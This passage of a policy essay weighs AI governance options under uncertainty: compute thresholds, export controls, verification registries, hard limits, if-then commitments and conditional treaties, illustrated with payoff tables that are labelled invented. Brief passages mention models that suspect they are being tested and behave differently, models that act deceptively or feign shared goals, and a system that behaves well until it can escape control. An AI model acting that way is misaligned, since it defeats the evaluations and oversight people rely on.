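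| Takeoff | Important | Hardware records stay objective when people can no longer evaluate the systems |
| Big AI | Moderate | It helps enforce competition policy |
| Plateau | Less immediate | There is less urgency, but building early creates readiness |

The technology CFG has in mind includes hardware that confirms a chip's location and the kind of task it is running, ways to assess a model without exposing its design, and logs that reveal tampering. CFG thinks Europe could supply this technology because neither the United States nor China would trust a system run by the other. It rates the difficulty as high. The technology needs sustained research before anyone can use it, both powers would have to accept it, and Europe might seem to take sides if only one power were inspected.

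Marsh calls keeping a deal possible perhaps the most robustly good set of interventions. That judgment is based on four futures, which range from an international slowdown to an unrestrained race between companies, but all four assume that very powerful AI is coming. CFG's Plateau scenario, which does not assume this, is therefore a more useful test. Verification passes it, because it would cause at most a small loss in that scenario.

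A registry is still not strictly a no-regret move. It costs money even in futures where nobody uses it, a government could abuse it to decide which companies get computing power, and a leaked copy would give saboteurs a list of targets. It can fairly be called "low-regret" as long as the law restricts who can see the data and what they can do with it.

### Export controls and what they leave behind

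The case for export controls is that a rival with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. Marsh thinks the controls probably help if AI arrives soon and the United States is trying to stay ahead without an agreement.

But controls also encourage smuggling, which moves chips to places where a registry will not show them, and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. That industry would make later controls less effective and an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors can track new chips most easily when nearly all come from a few known suppliers.

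An export rule can have irreversible effects even though Washington could repeal it in a day. The factories that China had built in response would stay open, and customers who had switched to Chinese chips might not switch back.

Suppose export controls keep a rival a year behind for four years, until its own chip factories catch up. If the most dangerous systems arrive in two years, the controls will have given the country that imposed them extra time when it mattered. If those systems arrive in eight years, that country will have lost its lead and some of its ability to verify compliance with a treaty. Whether the controls help therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives, and robustness analysis is supposed to make decisions less dependent on predictions of that kind.

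Even the effect on negotiations could depend on which country is reluctant to make a deal. A larger American lead may persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but it may also convince a reluctant United States that it does not need a deal.

These arguments are not backed by measurements, and Marsh reports that opinions within AI Futures differ. Measuring the side effect would require knowing how fast China, which had other reasons to develop its chip industry, would have done so without the controls. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence on a narrower question. It concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better training methods in rival states, because they probably already have enough hardware for that research. If so, the benefit of the controls must come mainly from limiting how many large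 models a rival can train and use.

Marsh is somewhat more hopeful about controls on chip-making equipment. These directly delay a rival's efforts to build its own chip industry, though in the long run they may also speed up the progress of the rival's equipment makers. Another proposal is to allow exports of chips with built-in verification devices. China would then have less reason to replace American chips, and the chips it bought would be easier to track.

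### How fast a fixed number ages

Reporting thresholds and hard limits are both set as a number of operations, but the danger depends on what a model can do. As algorithms improve, models need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed number misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training computation $F$ as follows:

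$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra computation helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family use the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

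$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years $L$ operations can achieve what took $L\,g^{t}$ operations at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower a limit of $L$ operations to $L/g^{t}$. If $g$ is 6, then after two years $10^{25}$ operations can achieve what took $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ at the start, and a limit of $10^{25}$ would have to fall to about $2.8 \times 10^{23}$.

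The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three LLaMA families imply such different values of $k$. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. An Alignment Forum post, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), suggests about 4.5-fold, and Barnett uses an older estimate of about threefold.

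Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in small experiments. They trained models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with at most $10^{19}$ operations. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

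| Yearly gain | Source | What $10^{25}$ buys after two years | Limit that holds capability constant after two years | Time until $10^{25}$ buys what $10^{26}$ did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.6 years |
| 3 | Older estimate used by Barnett | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.1 years |
| 4.5 | *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | $2.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.5 years |
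| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.3 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | $8.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 year |
| 50 | Ho and colleagues, top of range | $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ | 7 months |

A fixed compute threshold loses most of its meaning within a few years, except at the very bottom of the range, where nothing changes. That is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty or even amend a law.

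### Reporting thresholds that miss the frontier

Reporting costs too little to matter much in any future. But if the threshold is misplaced, the government could hear about some large models and miss more capable ones.

This has already begun. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

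Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, so a threshold at that level would miss them. The company called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

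CFG gives Europe nearly the opposite advice. It suggests considering a higher threshold than the $10^{25}$ in EU law, because frontier models use more and more computation. The two recommendations differ because a threshold can serve two purposes. A fixed number can't serve both for long, since sparing everyone except the few largest developers means raising it as training runs grow, while catching every model above a certain level of capability means lowering it as algorithms improve.

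A threshold in dollars has the same weakness. California's vetoed SB 1047 set one at \$100 million, and DeepSeek's cheaper model made it outdated within months. Winter and Bullock add that earlier versions of the bill had no cost threshold and used a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the threshold to reassure startups that the law would not affect them.

A dollar threshold becomes outdated even faster than one in operations because chips also become cheaper to use. Barnett estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If algorithms also improve sixfold each year, a capability that costs \$100 million to train today would cost about \$1.6 million in two years. DeepSeek's reported cost leaves out the experiments before the final training run, so it is not a clean test of this projection.

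Governments can fix an outdated reporting threshold fairly easily by letting an agency revise the number, or by asking for information that does not depend on it. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power between uses, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. An outdated hard limit is worse because it still blocks the largest training runs, and any benefits they would have brought, while developers build equally dangerous models below it.

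### Hard limits and the research that erodes them

Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models have improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training computation stayed fixed. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore slow yearly progress by a little under half if research continued as before. Because progress would continue under such a limit, the draft international agreement restricts some research as well as training.

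Enforcement would also become harder. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, performs $10^{25}$ operations in about 23 days at half its peak speed. If training became six times as efficient each year, then after two years 280 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and a cluster that small would be much harder for inspectors to find.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need about four years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the draft's main limit. If the draft's research restrictions failed completely, the same cluster could, two years later, match that result in about 40 days. The registry would then need to cover very small clusters, which would be more intrusive and expensive.

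The main counterargument is that limits on computation would slow algorithmic progress too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. If a limit halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would fall from a factor of 6 to about 2.4. After two years, $10^{25}$ operations would achieve what took $6 \times 10^{25}$ at the start, instead of what took $3.6 \times 10^{26}$.

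Barnett tested this argument against the history of the field, using 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations the original experiments for each innovation used and how much hardware they ran on, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under different limits. About half would still have been possible if regulators had allowed researchers no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from experiments that used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on eight much older chips.

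Barnett also co-wrote the draft agreement, so the finding is inconvenient for his own side. He concludes that limits on computation probably have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research.

The study probably understates how much computing power research needs. It counts only published successes, not failed experiments, later work to confirm that an idea holds up at a larger scale, or research that companies keep secret. It also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. But researchers with less computing power would use it more carefully, and might look for methods that need less of it.

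The requirements are also rising, and the operations used to develop an innovation have grown about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and about $10^{24}$ operations, unless its computation is negligible. A limit near those levels might slow research noticeably. But a quarter of the innovations used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips for testing, so a limit on the hardware each researcher can use would stop ideas that a limit on operations would allow.

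Some algorithms also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations but 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If many innovations are like this, developers under a low limit would miss much of the benefit, and the sixfold estimate would be too high for them because it assumes the same gain at every scale. The slow rate that Patel and Han found at $10^{19}$ operations fits that explanation. But they studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, and measured the results on fairly easy tests, so their rate may not apply to a limit a million times higher.

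The disclosure about Claude's training has revived the argument over how long a limit could last. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and that the strongest may have used more. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. On those figures, matching it would still take about $10^{26}$ operations, far more than a small hidden cluster can manage. The figures are one commentator's guesses, but he raises the right question, because a limit is useful for as long as the capabilities that governments fear need more computation than people can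 hide.

Other designs might last longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The limit covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms as well as training runs. Companies would log every workload, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The amount of computing power within the limit could still grow. If a company's total rose to 3.3 times its original level, 20 per cent of it would equal the original 66 per cent.

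OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As algorithms improved, developers would reach a fixed loss limit with less computation, so the limit would tighten automatically. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the skills, such as writing code, that models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a larger system but warn that developers could game the measure. A loss limit would also be harder to verify from outside than a compute limit, because counting a developer's chips doesn't reveal its model's loss.

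### Which futures each measure suits

| Measure | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Dangerous, and rivals cooperate | Dangerous, and rivals race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Holds up, with little benefit | Holds up | Holds up if someone keeps it current | Helps only with domestic developers |
| Registry and verification | Holds up, at a small loss | Holds up unless governments abuse it | Holds up best here | Holds up, and can expose smuggling |
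| Export control | Loses sales for little gain | Loses sales and encourages a rival industry | May make an agreement harder to check | Holds up if AI arrives soon |
| Hard limit | Depends on how low it is | Fails, at a high cost | Holds up if governments also restrict research or keep lowering it | Fails if only one side obeys it |

Registries and reporting do well in nearly every column, but they don't prevent anything by themselves. Export controls have the narrowest range of the four, although governments already use them, and they can damage the registry that a later limit would depend on. A government that wants to use export controls and keep the option of a later limit should at least allow exports of verifiable chips.

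A hard limit can still be the robust choice, as the earlier invented table showed, but a small loss of effectiveness could change that result. Under minimax regret, Cap now beat Build capacity by only 5 points, with a largest regret of 35 against 40. If better algorithms reduced the cap's payoff in the dangerous future from 70 to below 65, Build capacity's largest regret would fall below 35, and minimax regret would favour it instead. Restricting research might prevent that loss, but it would also delay more of the benefits if AI is safe. If that delay lowered the cap's payoff in the safe future by more than 5 points, the cap would also fall behind Build capacity.

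## Staged commitments and whether the warning comes in time

Supporters of robust planning usually answer the charge by proposing stages. Governments would build the means to restrict AI now, while that costs little, and commit to using them if a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that brings a stronger measure into force. The trigger should never fire if AI turns out to be safe, so society would keep most of the benefits, and if AI is dangerous, the restriction should arrive before the disaster. As in the earlier two-period model, the plan's value depends almost entirely on the chance of a timely warning.

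### Working back from the last safe date

The most detailed method for staging decisions comes from Dutch water management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, give every policy a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets its goals. The date depends on the scenario. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise might last until 2090 if the sea rises slowly, but only until 2060 if it rises fast.

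Planners then draw a map, like a metro map, of the routes from one measure to the next. In one illustrative map, current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Two would last a century in every scenario, a third would fail within about five years, and the fourth would fail in only one scenario. Choosing the fourth is reasonable as long as planners can still switch to another route later.

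To know when to switch, planners choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger value for each. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, find the last safe date for a decision by working backwards. If the current policy fails at time $T$, and studying, preparing and carrying out the next measure takes a lead time $L$, the last safe date is

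$$D = T - L.$$

If the dike fails in 2060 and replacing it takes 20 years, the government has to decide by 2040. The signal has to arrive before then, possibly before any floods have occurred.

Some signposts track outside forces that could make a policy fail, such as sea level, while others track the policy's performance through measures such as flood damage. Haasnoot and her co-authors explain that the outside forces often give an earlier and clearer signal, but damage may be more convincing to decision-makers. For AI, the outside force might be the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, and the measure of performance might be the number of serious accidents. A government that waits for accidents before acting will have less time to respond, although it will have better evidence.

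Even a good early signal may lead only to more study. When evidence appeared that the sea might rise faster than the Dutch Delta Programme had assumed, the programme commissioned research but did not speed up its plan. That was sensible for a danger decades away. If protective measures take years to put in place and the danger might arrive in months, waiting for more research would use up the time available.

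An option can also expire before the danger arrives. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments in AI would make it impossible to verify a halt, and that these become more likely the longer governments delay. They mention AI speeding up its own development, the spread of hardware and a less concentrated chip supply chain. The last safe date for a staged cap is therefore the earlier of the dates set by the danger and by the loss of verification.

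The method has spread well beyond the Netherlands. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers and found that governments in several countries had adopted the approach, but that the published guidance lacks depth on how to carry out adaptive plans. There is good evidence that planners can draw up a staged plan, but much less that governments will take an expensive later step when the trigger is reached.

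### If-then commitments

AI policy has a similar trigger. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay if they are not.

In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is giving a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about \$50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting weapons advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development as the model approaches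 this capability.

People who disagree about the future can accept such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the protections soon, while those who expect it late or never think the rule will require little more than some testing. Low-regret moves have much the same appeal, but a rule like this can require a drastic step.

The difficulty is knowing when a model has the capability. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most evaluators ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Because these questions are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. Karnofsky therefore suggests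 leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests show that a model is getting close to the capability.

Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody will ever be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model, and that the commitments may not be ready in time if progress is very fast. He also thought companies were unlikely to keep voluntary promises when that means giving up large commercial opportunities, so regulation would eventually have to replace those promises.

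Later events support that last warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Eleven other companies followed with similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy. Firstpost reported that the company had removed the requirement to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would instead argue each case on its merits, though he thought saying so openly was better than quietly breaking the promise later.

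Competition was a foreseeable reason for giving up the promise. Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was about to take the lead. A company cannot bind its rivals, so a trigger that only it respects becomes harder to obey as the race gets closer. This is an argument for putting triggers into law or a treaty.

Governments have done so only in part. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the frameworks, but Winter and Bullock describe the two American laws as transparency laws, which require developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. This is a much weaker obligation than having to stop when a trigger in the policy is met.

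*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have since met or nearly met them all, and that no pause followed. This suggests that behaviour which sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary once people are used to it, which is a reason to agree on the response beforehand. It does not show that governments would ignore a trigger they had signed, since nobody signed these.

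### Conditional treaties

A conditional treaty binds states to act when the trigger is met. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose one that would have to include the United States and China. Public AI safety institutes would set a training compute threshold and periodically test models above it during development. Accredited auditors would check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

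The wording leaves open what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Under the proposal, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause is required only if they determine that it does. A model that nobody has shown to be safe or dangerous meets neither condition, and with today's tests that could be the usual case. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that researchers regard model testing as immature, and they cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

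The burden of proof matters more here than the exact threshold. If development can continue until someone proves danger, poor tests make the trigger late. Requiring proof of safety before development continues means that poor tests cause false alarms instead, and the treaty becomes close to an immediate halt. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put the burden on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries, but supporters of these proposals accept that nobody can yet fully prove safety.

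*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an earlier post about the idea, argues that governments need the framework before the danger is visible, because another breakthrough like the transformer might lead to human-level AI after only a few months of training. If governments waited until then to start negotiating a treaty, it would come too late.

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged path in an annex to their draft halt agreement, which they present as one possible route and not as a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would test the inspections and negotiate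 the limits on training and research, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The last two stages would cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

In this sequence, no date or test result triggers the two countries' move from exchanging reports to accepting limits, so each step needs fresh political will. The early stages would still shorten the lead time for a halt, but a government could stop after the second without breaking any promise.

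### Adding a staged cap to the table

The invented table can now include a staged cap, under which governments sign the treaty and set up inspections at once but limit training only when the trigger is met.

| Option | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Partner cheats | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Build capacity | 89 | 94 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
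| Cap now | 80 | 60 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Staged cap | 87 | 85 | 60 | 32 | 32 | 10 |

*Invented payoffs; higher is better, except for regret.*

The staged cap loses a few points in the mild futures because of inspections and testing delays. It scores 10 points lower than Cap now in the dangerous future because the limit starts later. If a partner cheats, it does slightly better than Build capacity, since inspectors may notice the cheating while the government still has its own frontier programme.

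On these numbers, the staged cap has the highest worst payoff, the highest average payoff and by far the lowest maximum regret, at 10 points. With this option available, a planner no longer has to risk the large regret of either preparation or an immediate cap.

Suppose the trigger fires late, and the staged cap's payoff in the dangerous future falls from 60 to 30. Its largest regret rises to 40, so Cap wins again with a largest regret of 35. The result is the same whether the tests missed the danger, the governments argued for too long or the inspectors were not ready. The staged cap keeps its lead under minimax regret only if its payoff in the dangerous future stays above 35.

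How an analyst represents a late warning can decide the result. If the analyst treats it as a separate scenario, minimax regret favours Cap now however unlikely that scenario is. If the analyst averages over early and late warnings within the dangerous future, the staged cap's payoff there is $30 + 30v$, where $v$ is the chance that the trigger fires in time. The staged cap then beats Cap now whenever $v$ is above one in six.

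Expected payoffs give a demanding but more informative test. Let $p$ be the chance that AI is dangerous, leave cheating aside, and treat the two mild futures as equally likely. The staged cap does better on average than Cap now if

$$p < \frac{16}{56-30v},$$

and better than Build capacity if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{5.5}{30v}.$$

| Chance of a timely trigger | Build capacity is best if $p$ is | Staged cap is best if $p$ is | Cap now is best if $p$ is |
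|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4–17% | 17–55% | above 55% |
| 50% | 4–27% | 27–39% | above 39% |
| 30% | 4–35% | never | above 35% |

*Calculated from the invented payoffs. Below about 4 per cent, waiting is best.*

If the trigger is reliable, the staged cap is the best choice for people with very different views about the danger. If the trigger has only an even chance of coming in time, the staged cap is best only for people within a narrow range of those views. If the chance is below about 34 per cent, the staged cap is never the best on average, and the choice is again between preparing and capping now.

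False alarms do less damage in this example. Suppose the trigger fires by mistake when AI is safe, and the payoff falls from 85 to 62 before governments correct the error. The staged cap's largest regret becomes 33, still slightly below that of Cap now. A government using minimax regret should therefore prefer a trigger that sometimes fires too early to one that may fire too late. But it cannot make the trigger too sensitive, because other governments may stop complying after a few false alarms.

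### How much warning tests can give

A buffer gives enough warning only if it is wide enough for the speed of progress. If test scores rise by $r$ points a month and governments need $L$ months to act, the trigger has to be at least

$$b = rL$$

points below the dangerous score. At 5 points a month and a lead time of a year, that is 60 points. If progress doubles in speed, it is 120, which is impossible on a test marked out of 100.

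Scores on a hard new test could rise faster than that. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Suppose a model scored 70 per cent eight months later, an average rise of almost 9 points a month. If danger began at a score of 70, a trigger at 20 would give less than six months' warning at that pace, and no trigger on the test could give a year's.

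ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, though, and people who design such tests look for problems that current models cannot solve. A steep rise on one test therefore does not mean that the ability to cause harm rises as steeply. Differences in how people set up a model are a bigger worry for a treaty. Karnofsky warns that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing might show it with different prompts, further training or more tools. If better tools added 30 points to a model's score, an inspector testing without them could think the model was well below the trigger when a more skilful user had already taken it past that point.

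Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability, so a sudden jump in one that inspectors don't test for would not set off the trigger. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not show how they behave elsewhere.

More realistic tests take longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial close to the one Karnofsky proposed. They studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about the models tested, but those dated from mid-2025, and developers had moved on to newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

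### How long governments take

Treaties and agencies usually take years to set up. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, eleven years after the first nuclear attacks, and expanded its mandate under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. Winter and Bullock add that institutions often misjudge exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year.

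Some institutions have moved faster. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later the institutes had jointly tested a new Claude model. But testing a model with its developer's consent is much easier than stopping a developer that objects.

Governments can shorten the lead time by doing the slow work before the trigger fires. Suppose negotiating a treaty takes two years, setting up inspections another two, and putting a limit into force three months. If nothing is ready, the trigger has to give more than four years' warning. If the treaty and the inspections are already in place, three months' warning is enough, and even a test whose results change quickly might provide that.

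Staging therefore requires more commitment than it first appears to. A government that only hires experts and studies verification still has to negotiate an agreement. To get the short lead time, it has to sign a binding agreement before it knows whether AI is dangerous, and give up the right to reconsider when the trigger is met.

AI could also help governments act faster. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler suggests that AI systems will help to design verification, find acceptable terms and deploy defences, which would allow a rapid change of policy "late in the game, but before a crisis". Drexler wants detailed plans ready by then. This could reduce $L$, but faster AI progress also reduces the warning, and nobody knows which will shrink more. Governments would also be relying on advanced AI to help them restrain advanced AI.

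### Evidence that danger arrives gradually

So far AI has not gone from harmless to catastrophic in one step, which makes the case against relying on warnings much weaker than it would otherwise be. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It did rule out the next threshold. A treaty could use the lower threshold as a signal to prepare for the higher one.

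Governments have also begun to require companies to report accidents short of disaster. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

These are reasons to think that some warning is likely and that governments will notice it. They are weaker evidence that governments would limit training in response, because reporting rules mostly produce information. Scholefield and colleagues think people may act only after concrete harm, and favour such rules partly because reports of smaller harms can build support for acting before a large one occurs. That could work for misuse, which may cause many small incidents first, but it is less promising for a system that behaves well until it can escape control.

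### A treaty that began with partial cuts

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that a binding agreement can start with partial limits and end in a ban. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989.

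Article 2 of the original Montreal Protocol first froze each country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level. Consumption could not exceed 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, or 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these limits by ten years. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

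The parties could tighten the limits so quickly because the treaty already included a procedure for doing so. Article 6 required a review based on scientific and technical evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If the parties could not reach consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority of those voting could adopt them, provided that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision then bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without new ratification. Under the draft halt agreement, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a change.

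The protocol also put the burden of proof on opponents of one of its cuts. The reduction to 50 per cent would take effect on a fixed date unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The stricter limit therefore did not depend on anyone detecting a trigger in time.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the consequences of starting too gently. The original cuts would not have stopped ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but the damage grew slowly enough for governments to strengthen the cuts, and the ozone layer can recover over several decades. Companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs. If a first limit on AI training is too loose, there may be no chance to tighten it, and no substitute would provide all the benefits of the forbidden systems.

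An AI treaty could still copy the automatic tightening, with a cap that takes effect on a set date unless members agree that the evidence of safety justifies postponing it. This would protect against a late warning, though not against a disaster before that date. If AI is safe, it would cost more than the staged cap in the table, because the limit would apply even without an alarm. How much more depends on whether governments convinced that AI is safe could win the votes to stop it.
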